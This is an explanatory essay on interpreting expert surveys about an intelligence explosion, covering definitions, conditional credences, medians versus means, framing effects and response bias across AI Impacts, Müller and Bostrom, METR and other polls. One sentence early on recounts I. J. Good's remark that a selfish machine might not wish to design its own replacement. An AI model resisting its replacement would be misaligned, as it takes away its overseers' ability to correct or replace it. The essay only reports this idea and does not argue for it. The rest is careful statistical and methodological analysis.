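# How to Weigh the Spread of Expert Opinion on Whether an Intelligence Explosion Will Occur

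## What is an intelligence explosion, and what exactly are experts asked about it?

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI, so that progress becomes many times faster within a few years or less. Nobody has observed one. Some researchers think one is almost certain and others think it is almost impossible, but people who give very different estimates have sometimes answered different questions.

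### Good's argument and its present form

The British statistician Irving John Good gave the idea its name. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. In an earlier discussion of the idea, Good (1962) remarked that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement, and that people could get round this by letting it improve itself, for example by becoming larger.

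Good's argument leaves out how much better each machine is and how long each redesign takes. Suppose the first redesign takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the last. The total time, 12 + 6 + 3 + … months, never exceeds 24 months, so in theory any number of redesigns fits into two years. If every redesign instead takes twelve months and brings the same percentage gain, the machines improve at a steady yearly rate. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, notes that many people have disputed Good's conclusion and recasts the issue as one of returns, meaning how much further improvement a mind gets by using its abilities to improve itself.

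The version now under debate requires only automated AI research, which is less demanding than Good's machine. Automated AI research means that AI systems do the work of the people who develop frontier models (the most capable models of their time). In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define the event as AI itself dramatically speeding up AI progress, so that gains that would normally take years arrive within months or even sooner. As AI systems get better and faster at research, they enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems that enlarge it again. Chan, Winter and colleagues concentrate on software because a developer can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas new chips and data centres take years to build. They also list frictions, such as diminishing returns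 and scarce computing power for experiments, and judge that the gains from automation are not yet large enough to set off an explosion.

### Three claims in one question

The question "Will there be an intelligence explosion?" combines three claims: that AI systems will take over AI research (automation), that progress will then speed up by a stated factor (acceleration), and that this will happen by a stated date (timing). Good's forecast shows why these claims should be assessed separately. Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes him as calling an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. The century ended without one, which is evidence against Good's timing but very little evidence about whether his feedback loop would work.

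Both automation and acceleration come in degrees, so a forecast needs a threshold for each. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, used a low threshold for automation in their interviews: systems able to "meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". Current systems arguably meet it, since Chan and colleagues describe systems that already assist with or carry out major parts of the work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, set a much higher threshold with their "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human team without AI.

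Acceleration is usually measured as a speed-up, meaning how many times faster AI progress runs than it did in a stated earlier period. Lifland and colleagues report an estimate by METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic now progresses at about twice its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. A twofold speed-up is an acceleration, but well short of years of progress in months. If a yes-or-no question doesn't state a factor, each respondent has to decide whether a speed-up of that size counts.

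A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is as likely as heads on a fair coin has a 50% credence in rain. A conditional credence is the probability a person gives to a claim assuming something else happens. For example, a football supporter may give her team a 10% chance of winning the cup, but a 50% chance if it reaches the final.

Now take a researcher whose credence in automation is 70%, and whose conditional credence in a tenfold speed-up, given automation, is 40%. If she thinks that the explosion cannot happen without automation, her credence in the explosion is the product:

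0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28, or 28%.

The other 72% consists of 30% for no automation and 42% for automation without a tenfold speed-up. Reporting her view as "40%" leaves out the 30% chance she gives to no automation. The omission matters even more for a colleague who shares her 40% but gives automation only 10%, because his credence in the explosion is 4%. If a survey asked them both to assume automation, they would give the same answer. If she places half of her 28% before 2035, her credence in an explosion by that year is 14%, so she can truthfully answer 40%, 28% or 14%, depending on the question.

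Forecasters' actual answers also show a gap between the two kinds of credence. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that surveys experts and forecasters, ran a pilot with eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people chosen for their unusually accurate record on short-range questions. The typical superforecaster gave a threefold acceleration an 8% chance, but 18% on the assumption that AI systems outdo human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The specialists' estimate barely changed, from 20% to 20.5%. With so few people these figures are only suggestive, but most of the gap between the groups disappeared once both assumed the same thing about automation.

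### What the main surveys ask

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group that polls authors from leading AI conferences and journals. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) includes three separate questions about an intelligence explosion, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the answers from 2016, 2022 and 2023. Two of the three questions start from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A fourth round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, kept that definition, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

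Before AI Impacts ran its survey, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, put a similar question to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They used a less demanding definition of HLMI, under which a machine only has to match an ordinary person's work in most occupations. The publication Cybernews conducted a looser poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

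| Survey | Event | Time allowed | What respondents assume first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, feedback argument | A feedback loop "could cause" technological progress to become over ten times faster | Under 5 years | AI systems do nearly all research and development |
| AI Impacts, rate of progress | Global technological improvement increases dramatically, "e.g. by a factor of ten" | 2 or 30 years after HLMI | HLMI exists |
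| AI Impacts, superintelligence | Machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions" | 2 or 30 years after HLMI | HLMI exists |
| Müller and Bostrom | Machine intelligence "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" | 2 or 30 years after HLMI | HLMI exists, on the easier definition |
| METR and the Forecasting Research Institute | AI progress runs three times faster than in 2018–2024 | A two-year period before 2029 | Nothing, in the basic version |
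| Field and colleagues | AI builds better AI, ever faster, until the process is "self-sustaining" and needs no human | None stated | Nothing |
| Cybernews, in Playtech | A system helps to create a better version of itself, which can continue with little human intervention | Respondents choose a period | Nothing |

A consistent expert cannot give an event a higher probability than something it requires. The thirty-year version of a question must therefore get at least as high a probability as the two-year version. Few of the other pairs of questions can be ranked this way, because a wording that is stricter about speed may be looser about the date or the cause.

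The Cybernews wording is the easiest to satisfy because it sets no speed and allows human involvement, and 26.2% of respondents said such systems already exist. Muehlhauser (2012) also left speed out of his definition, which requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans, so a process that took forty years would qualify.

The question about superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI is a weak test of the explosion for the same reason. It concerns the level machines reach, and three decades of ordinary progress might get them there. AI Impacts also explains "vastly better" as vastly more capable or vastly cheaper, so a machine that matched people in every job at a hundredth of the cost would arguably qualify. The two-year versions are much closer to an explosion.

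A tenfold acceleration of all technology is a high bar, because technology includes drugs, power stations and everything else that people must test and build in the physical world. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments and supply chains take time. A researcher could expect AI progress to run ten times faster and still answer "unlikely" to this question. But AI Impacts also makes the feedback-argument question easier to agree with, by asking how likely the argument is to be "broadly correct" when its conclusion is only that the loop *could* have this effect. Someone who gives the acceleration a 15% chance might well give the argument a higher probability. Grace and colleagues nevertheless caption the answers as the chance that technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years of HLMI,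 which is a stronger claim than the one on the questionnaire.

HLMI is also an awkward starting point because it covers every task, from surgery to wiring a house, while the present argument needs only the automation of AI research. On that argument, the explosion may well come *before* HLMI and bring it about. A respondent who thinks so has no obvious way to answer a question about the two years after HLMI, because the largest acceleration may already be over by then.

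METR's version covers only AI progress and uses a lower factor, threefold. It measures progress by effective compute, the computing power a developer would have needed to match a newer model using older algorithms. A model with twice the compute and algorithms that need half as much of it counts as a fourfold gain. Because such gains multiply, progress that is three times faster achieves the same multiple in a third of the time. If effective compute grew a thousandfold over the six years from 2018 to 2024 (a round number for illustration), it would have to grow another thousandfold in two. The question does not specify a cause, so a large enough burst of spending could satisfy it without any feedback loop. The two years must end before 2029, so a forecaster who is certain of an explosion in 2035 should answer close to zero.

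Field and colleagues use the strictest definition with regard to the human role. Under it, a laboratory where AI does 95% of the research and progress is ten times faster has not had an intelligence explosion if the process still depends on its staff. The definition doesn't specify how much faster progress must be or by when, and they used it to start a conversation, so their interviews yield reasons more than probabilities.

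The Forecasting Research Institute has also studied the subject indirectly through a recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a round of questions on the explosion mechanism, covering coding benchmarks, junior hiring, company valuations and data-centre capacity. Those questions will eventually have clear answers, but none of them is about the explosion itself. An earlier LEAP question included a "rapid" scenario for 2030 in which AI compresses years of research into days and weeks. The institute first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. But respondents had estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most closely resembled it, and a scenario can be the closest of those offered without having come true. *A major flaw in the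 Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticised this mismatch, and a comment under *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute then changed its wording.

### Means, medians and odds

Surveys usually summarize many probability estimates with one number, such as the mean or the median. The mean is the average, and the median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted. If five researchers give 2%, 5%, 10%, 40% and 93%, the mean is 30% and the median is 10%. When Müller and Bostrom's respondents estimated the probability of superintelligence within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the mean was 19% and the median was 10%, because some high answers pulled the mean up. For superintelligence within thirty years, the mean was 62%, below the median of 75%. The gap can be larger for dates. The median year their respondents gave for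 an even chance of HLMI was 2040, but the mean was 2081, because answers could be as late as the year 5000 but no earlier than the present.

Multiplying a group's median answers to separate questions can give a different result from multiplying each person's answers and then taking the median. Suppose three people give automation probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and give an explosion, if automation happens, probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%, in the same order. Both medians are 50%, and multiplying them gives 25% for the explosion. But the three people's own products are 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

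Odds express a probability p as the ratio p/(1 − p). A credence of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, or one to four, and 80% to odds of 4. Evidence multiplies the odds, so an observation that is three times as likely if an explosion is coming as if one is not triples them. Someone at 20% should then move to odds of 0.75, or about 43%, and someone at 80% to odds of 12, or about 92%.

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at 50%, about −1.39 at 20% and +1.39 at 80%. On this scale the same observation shifts both people by 1.10, although one gained 23 percentage points and the other 12. The scale also spreads out the extremes. Going from 1% to 2% is a shift of 0.70, while going from 50% to 51% is a shift of only 0.04.

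## How are AI researchers' credences distributed?

AI researchers' credences cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked conference authors how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion is to be broadly correct. Each time, a fifth to a quarter put it at 20% or lower, about a tenth put it above 80%, and the rest were spread fairly evenly in between. Most researchers think the fastest versions of an explosion are unlikely. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would become vastly better than people within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). A much smaller poll in 2012 and 2013 found the same median.

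### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

For that earlier poll, Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people and received 170 replies, a response rate of 31%. The people invited came from four groups with different backgrounds, so the pooled result depends heavily on who replied.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median, superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Median, within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
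| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 10% | 60% |
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 | 29% | 5% | 50% |
| All respondents | 170 | 31% | 10% | 75% |

The pooled median of 75% for superintelligence within thirty years is higher than the median in three of the four groups. People from the conferences on artificial general intelligence sent in more than two-fifths of the replies, and their median was 90%. That community holds that AI research should return to building general intelligence, so its members had probably thought about the subject more than most, but they had also chosen a field that makes sense mainly to people who expect it to succeed. Among the most cited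 authors the median was 50%. Someone who quotes only the pooled figure therefore gives a misleading idea of what established AI researchers thought. (Some people belonged to more than one group, and Müller and Bostrom counted their replies once in each.)

The group medians for superintelligence within two years range only from 5% to 15%, but individual answers varied far more. Half of all respondents answered 10% or less, and the mean was 19%, so the other half must have averaged at least 28%.

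The answers for thirty years were even more scattered. Their standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean, was 35 percentage points, compared with about 29 for answers spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The larger figure means that many answers were near 0 or 100%, so few people probably held a view close to the mean of 62%.

Some respondents seriously doubted that HLMI will ever exist, which this question assumes. When asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, 17.8% ticked the option that no method ever will, and 28 people answered "never" when asked by what year they would be 90% confident that HLMI would exist. The medians in the table include these people's answers about a world they may have thought impossible, but do not reflect their doubt.

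### Who answered the AI Impacts surveys

The later surveys are larger and draw on a more clearly defined population. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 survey, which was sent to researchers with papers at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. AI Impacts drew on the same two conferences again in 2022. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, it widened the search to six conferences and journals and offered each participant $50.

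| Survey | Researchers contacted | Respondents | Response rate | Answers on the explosion argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 232 |
| 2022 | About 4,271 | 738 | 17% | 386 |
| 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% | 299 |

Far fewer people answered the explosion questions than took the surveys, because AI Impacts kept the questionnaire short by giving each respondent a random selection of questions. In 2023, nobody received more than one of the three explosion questions, which drew 879 responses in total, from about 32% of the sample. The random selection should not bias the results, but it does make them noisier. Although the 2023 survey had nearly four times as many respondents as the previous one, fewer people answered its question about the explosion argument. The surveys' low response rates could bias the results if people with unusual views were more or less willing to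 reply.

The wording of the explosion questions stayed the same, so their results can be compared over time. There is no usable figure between 2016 and 2022. Another team ran a follow-up in 2019, but it reworded many questions and changed the definition of HLMI, so AI Impacts considers much of the data not directly comparable.

### Is the argument broadly correct?

AI Impacts asked respondents to choose one of five ranges for the probability that the feedback argument, including its claim of a tenfold acceleration in under five years, is broadly correct.

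| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| *All answers above 40%* | *51%* | *54%* | *53%* |
| *All answers above 60%* | *29%* | *33%* | *29%* |

In the 2025 journal version of the 2023 results, Grace and colleagues mislabel one appendix chart. They attach the percentage ranges to the labels in reverse order, so "quite likely" appears beside 0–20% instead of 81–100%, the range used in the questionnaire.

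An even split would put 20% of researchers in each of the five ranges. In 2023 the lower four ranges each held between 20% and 24%, and only the top range held clearly fewer. The groups at both ends are too large to dismiss as a fringe, but in each survey at least twice as many researchers gave a probability of 20% or below as gave one above 80%.

A flat distribution implies that individuals disagree a great deal. Two of the 2023 respondents picked at random have only about a 22% chance of having chosen the same range, and about a 43% chance of having chosen ranges at least two apart, such as "unlikely" and "likely". So a journalist who asks two AI researchers about the explosion argument may well hear two quite different views, neither of them unusual.

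AI Impacts reports the median as "about even chance" in all three surveys, which makes the typical view sound more balanced than it was. In 2016, 49% of respondents chose one of the two lowest ranges, so the median fell in the middle range by only one percentage point, which is two or three people. If answers were spread evenly within each range, the median would be between 41% and 44% in each survey. Placing every answer at the midpoint of its range gives means of 44%, 45% and 44%.

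A mean of 44% could come from very different groups. All the respondents might have put the argument at 44%, each of them unsure. Or 44% of them might have been certain that it is right and 56% certain that it is wrong. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, separates these cases. If everyone agrees, it is zero. If the group consists of two certain camps, it is

0.44 × 0.56 ≈ 0.246,

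the largest value possible with that mean. Using midpoints again, the 2023 answers have a variance of about 0.065, or 27% of the maximum. Many respondents were therefore unsure themselves, and the group as a whole looks less like two opposed camps than a few confident sceptics and believers would suggest.

For Müller and Bostrom's poll, the same calculation puts the variance in answers about superintelligence within thirty years at 52% of the maximum, nearly twice the share for the explosion argument. The variance was 0.35², or about 0.12, out of a possible 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24. Part of the difference may come from the answer format, since Müller and Bostrom let people choose exactly 0% or 100%, while midpoints can't be more extreme than about 10% and 90%. They also polled groups with different outlooks, including one strongly committed to general AI.

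### What "54%" means

AI Impacts' summary of the 2022 results reports that 54% of respondents chose "about even" or a higher range, and correctly adds that this corresponds to a probability above 40%. It is easy to drop that qualification and conclude that most AI researchers think an intelligence explosion is at least 50% likely, which does not follow.

The middle range, "about even chance", runs from 41% to 60%, so it includes people whose credence is below 50%. In 2022, 33% of respondents chose a higher range, and in 2023, 29% did. The share who gave the argument a probability of 50% or more is therefore between 33% and 54% for 2022, and between 29% and 53% for 2023. If most people who chose the middle range meant exactly 50%, that share is near the upper limit, but the share who thought the argument more likely right than wrong is close to the lower limit. About half of AI researchers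 gave the argument a probability above 40%, and about three in ten gave it more than 60%.

The shortened version also leaves out the argument's condition that AI systems do nearly all research and development. A researcher who accepts the reasoning but expects people to keep doing most research for centuries should tick "quite likely" and still assign a credence near zero to an explosion in her lifetime.

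### What researchers expect after HLMI

The other two questions ask for exact percentages. These are the median answers, with the number of respondents in brackets.

| Event, assuming that HLMI exists | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines vastly better than humans at all professions within 2 years | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
| The same within 30 years | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |
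| Technological improvement dramatically faster, for example tenfold, within 2 years | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
| The same within 30 years | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |

Researchers give a low but far from negligible probability to a rapid jump after HLMI, and a much higher probability to the same changes happening within a generation. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not overall expect an intelligence explosion but gave it substantial credence. That conclusion is reasonable given the two-year answers, which measure belief in an explosion much better than the thirty-year answers do.

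The medians for machines vastly better than humans are close to those from the more technical groups in Müller and Bostrom's poll. The most cited authors in that poll gave 5% within two years of HLMI and 50% within thirty, and the Greek researchers gave 5% and 55%. The two polls defined HLMI differently, so the match may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that the 90% median from the conferences on artificial general intelligence was unusual for the field, and that the pooled 75% overestimated technical AI researchers' credence.

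Respondents assigned higher probabilities to a tenfold acceleration of technology than to machines vastly better than humans. A person can consistently do this if they think the acceleration doesn't require such machines. Large numbers of cheap machines that only match good human researchers could also produce it, if there were enough computers to run them on.

Grace and colleagues showed that machine-learning researchers' answers in 2016 varied widely around the median of 10%. A quarter of the respondents gave machines a chance of 1% or less of becoming vastly better than humans within two years of HLMI, and another quarter gave 25% or more. These views are only 24 percentage points apart, but their odds (1 to 99 and 1 to 3) differ by a factor of 33, so moving someone from one to the other would take very strong evidence. For explosive technological improvement within two years of HLMI,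 the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 50%, a ratio of 19 in odds, so a quarter of the researchers gave it at least an even chance.

All these figures assume HLMI, so a rough unconditional credence also needs a forecast of when it will arrive. The 2023 respondents' combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of being feasible by 2047. Multiplying by the 20% median for a tenfold acceleration within two years gives

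0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10,

or a 10% chance of HLMI by 2047 followed within two years by technology improving ten times faster. For machines vastly better than humans the figure is 5%. These are only illustrations, since the product of two group figures need not match what a typical respondent believes. The date matters a great deal too. AI Impacts also asked some respondents when all occupations would become fully automatable, which sounds like much the same milestone, and their combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116. With that date in place of 2047, the same 10% would cover a period that runs into the next century. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so a better calculation is possible, in which each person's forecast of HLMI is multiplied by that same person's answer about what follows.

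### Little change from 2016 to 2023

Researchers' answers about an intelligence explosion barely changed between 2016 and 2023. Four of the five medians or median ranges were the same in both years. The fifth, the median chance of machines vastly better than humans within thirty years, rose from 50% to 60% by 2022 and was still 60% in 2023.

Medians alone are weak evidence of stability. People like to answer in round numbers, so a median can stay at exactly 10% or 20% while many answers on either side of it change. The share of answers in each of the five ranges for the explosion argument is a better test. With about 300 answers, a share of 24% has a margin of error of roughly five percentage points, and a difference between two surveys of this size has to be about seven points to be distinguishable from chance. No range's share changed by more than three points between 2016 and 2023. The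 largest change between consecutive surveys was in "likely", which rose from 17% in 2016 to 26% in 2022, then fell to 20% in 2023. Some of that rise was probably a shift from the top range, "quite likely", which fell from 12% to 7% over the same period.

The wider sample in 2023 seems unlikely to have hidden a real change, because Grace and colleagues found that authors from the newly added conferences and journals held similar opinions to those from NeurIPS and ICML, at least about when AI would reach various milestones.

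The stability is notable because the same researchers' forecasts of *when* HLMI would arrive changed substantially. The combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between the two. Researchers evidently took the new systems as evidence that powerful AI was closer, but not as evidence about how it would affect the pace of progress. That could be sensible, since a model's ability to write good essays is little evidence about whether research meets diminishing returns. The stability could also mean that many respondents had no settled view of the explosion for the new systems to change, and answered as people answer any unfamiliar question. The surveys do not show which explanation is right.

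Researchers also seem to underestimate how much they disagree about when HLMI will arrive. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), more than half of the respondents guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher, although their forecasts varied widely. By 2023 that share had fallen to 44%, while 46% thought they disagreed "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". If researchers also underestimate their disagreement about an intelligence explosion, one researcher's claim that "most people in the field" share her view is not reliable evidence that they do.

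### The newer polls

Researchers gave the 2023 answers in October of that year, before AI systems took on major parts of the work of AI research. The fourth round of the AI Impacts survey, which ran in December 2024, is the natural place to look for a change. AI Impacts' announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes a survey on the pace of AI progress and the nature and impacts of advanced systems, but gives no result for an intelligence explosion. A search did not find the full results paper, so it is unclear whether the fourth round repeated the explosion questions and, if it did, how researchers answered.

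The Cybernews poll of October 2026 is more recent but much weaker evidence. Only about 27 of its 103 respondents (26.2%) said that self-improving systems already exist. Even if the respondents were a random sample of the field, the margin of error would be more than eight percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 18% to 35%. The loose wording is a bigger problem, because a respondent could count current systems that help write and test their successors' software as self-improving and still think a tenfold acceleration very unlikely. The result suggests that a sizeable minority of researchers see the beginnings of a feedback loop today. Comparing it with the AI Impacts figures cannot show whether belief in an explosion has risen or fallen since 2023.

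## Do the survey answers show what researchers believe?

The surveys give only a rough picture of what AI researchers believe about an intelligence explosion. Answers to two versions of nearly the same question sometimes differed by decades. Many respondents had probably never settled on a number before taking the survey. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive.

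### Do the answers fit together?

The median answers from 2023 look inconsistent at first. The median probability was 41–60% for the feedback argument (probably near the bottom of that range), but only 20% for a tenfold acceleration of technology within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and 10% for vastly better machines.

The different time spans explain much of the gap. The feedback argument allows almost five years for the acceleration, and people who gave 20% for two years also gave 80% for thirty, so we can estimate what they would have said about five. If the probability rises in a straight line between those two points, it reaches 26% after five years. If every year instead brings the same chance as each of the first two, that chance is about 10.6%, and the probability after five years is

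1 − 0.894⁵ ≈ 0.43, or 43%.

A constant yearly chance can't be quite right, because the cumulative chance would then reach 97% after thirty years. A smooth curve through both medians, with a yearly chance that slowly falls, gives about 35%.

The wording can account for the rest. Agreeing that a feedback loop *could* cause the acceleration is easier than predicting that it will. The questions also start from different points. The survey told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" when they considered HLMI, so people might still be doing most research when it first exists, whereas the feedback argument assumes that AI systems already do nearly all of it. A researcher who expects that changeover to take three years could reasonably give a low probability to the acceleration happening within two years of HLMI and a high probability to the argument.

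The 10% for vastly better machines is harder to compare because the feedback argument doesn't require such machines. The same two calculations raise it only to between 15% and 23% after five years.

The medians therefore don't prove that researchers contradict themselves, and they can't show whether any one person did, because nobody in 2023 answered more than one of the three explosion questions. Elsewhere in the survey, respondents gave probabilities that the same milestone would be reached by several dates. Of 2,752 people, 206 (about one in thirteen) gave a later date a lower probability than an earlier one, which is impossible, so Grace and colleagues discarded their answers. The feedback question takes only one answer, so careless replies to it can't be told apart from careful ones.

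The question about the rate of progress is a better guide to what researchers think will happen than the feedback question, which is about the quality of an argument.

### Framing effects

A framing effect is a difference in answers caused by how a question is asked. AI Impacts measured one by randomly assigning each respondent to one of two formats for all the survey's questions about when AI would reach a milestone. Half the respondents got the fixed-probabilities format and estimated the number of years until the milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half got the fixed-years format and estimated the probability that AI would reach the milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years (40 instead of 50 for HLMI, because of an old mistake that AI Impacts kept for consistency). Random assignment makes the two halves alike on average, so a large difference between their answers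 must come from the format.

Respondents given the fixed-probabilities version put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those given the fixed-years version put it 34 years away. The fixed-years version also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. Both versions ask for points on the same curve, so a person with a settled forecast should give equivalent answers to either. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate and gave them equal weight, so the published date of 2047 combines one group's 2040 with the other's 2057.

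An even larger gap appears between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations. HLMI covers every *task*, while a second milestone, which AI Impacts calls full automation of labour, covers every *occupation*. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, but respondents' combined forecasts have always put it much later.

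| Survey | 10% chance, all tasks | 10% chance, all occupations | 50% chance, all tasks | 50% chance, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2023 the two dates for a 50% chance were 69 years apart, while the dates for a 10% chance were only ten years apart. The wording apparently matters most for the distant future, about which respondents have the least evidence.

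This comparison is harder to interpret than the one between fixed years and fixed probabilities, because the questions differed by more than one word. Only the questions about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. People who forecast full automation had first considered four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over. Grace and colleagues suggest that thinking through examples may have led people to give later dates. They also suspect that some people associated occupations, but not tasks, with physical work, or took "automatable" to mean that employers would have adopted the machines. The survey results can't distinguish between these explanations.

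AI researcher was one of the four jobs, and the combined forecast for its full automation came later than the one for HLMI, although HLMI includes every task that AI researchers do. Respondents' suggestions for the last occupation to be automated also fell most often into computer and mathematical work, the category that includes their own. A survey that framed the explosion in terms of occupations would therefore probably find that researchers expect the feedback loop to start much later.

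Framing can also make a narrow claim seem likelier than a broad one that includes it. AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. It asked others how likely this was to happen through people's inability to control advanced AI, which is only one possible cause. The narrower question received higher answers, with a median of 10% against 5% and a mean of 19.4% against 16.2%. It had 661 respondents and the broader one had 1,321, so the difference in means is unlikely to be due to chance. Describing a mechanism may have made the outcome easier to imagine. The feedback argument also describes a mechanism, while the question about the rate of progress gives only the result, so the same effect may have raised the feedback argument's answers.

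Not every change in wording affects the answers. When AI Impacts added a fifth example to its description of AI safety research, people's views on how much to prioritize it did not measurably change.

Nobody has measured the framing effect for the feedback argument, because AI Impacts gave everyone the same wording. Judging by the related questions, a different wording could plausibly move the median by ten or twenty percentage points. An effect of that size is compatible with the stability of the answers between 2016 and 2023, because a wording that pushes answers up or down will do so in every survey, just as the gap between tasks and occupations appeared in all three. AI Impacts could measure the effect by giving half of a future sample the word "will" instead of "could", or a box for an exact percentage instead of five ranges.

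### Who answers

If the 15% of researchers who took the 2023 survey have different views from the rest, the results suffer from participation bias. To reduce this bias, AI Impacts described the topic in its invitations only as the future of AI progress and sent at least four reminders. It also offered everyone $50 after a test on a small group showed that the reward substantially raised the response rate. However, the emails linked to the earlier surveys, so recipients could see what kind of questions to expect.

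Grace and colleagues used public information to compare 369 randomly chosen respondents with 589 people who had not responded. Researchers from industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the whole group, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Most of these characteristics were not significantly related to views on when HLMI would arrive or how it would turn out. But women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, and people whose first degree was from Asia expected HLMI eleven years earlier than the rest.

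These checks are reassuring about the HLMI forecasts, but they did not cover the explosion questions. They also can't detect a difference of opinion between respondents and non-respondents with similar careers. Suppose that researchers who give the feedback argument more than a 60% chance of being correct were about 1.6 times as likely to respond as everyone else, an imbalance about as large as the one for industry. They made up 29% of respondents in 2023, but their true share of the field would then be about 20%. If they were instead less likely to respond by the same factor, their true share would be about 40%.

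Another possible bias is that people with a cause to promote were more willing to take part. Grace and colleagues reply that only 10.3% of respondents had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. This makes it unlikely that committed campaigners dominated the sample, although nobody knows the corresponding share among those who did not respond. The published figures conflict on whether people who had thought more about the subject gave different answers. In one table, 71% of respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about it gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. In another, the median for those who had thought more was 5%. These figures cannot describe the same people, because if 71% of a group gave more than a 10% chance, the group's median must be above 10%.

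Some critics object to the choice of conferences. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, points out that AI Impacts left out FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on AI and ethics. She ignored her invitation to take the survey, and suspects that such surveys attract junior people and people eager to be heard. Highly cited authors did respond at a lower rate, which supports her point about seniority, but citation counts had no significant effect on forecasts of HLMI.

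Grace and her colleagues defend the survey by saying that they contacted more people and drew on more conferences than before. That answers an older complaint about small numbers, but it doesn't answer Mitchell's, because all six conferences and journals mainly publish technical work. For the same reason, it doesn't answer her to say that the results from the four added venues closely match those from the original two. How much it matters that the survey leaves out other researchers depends on the subject. People who study the social effects of AI have an obvious claim to be heard on its dangers. Whether automated research would meet diminishing returns is a more technical question, and people who publish technical papers are a reasonable group to ask about it, provided that nobody presents their answers as the view of everyone who studies AI.

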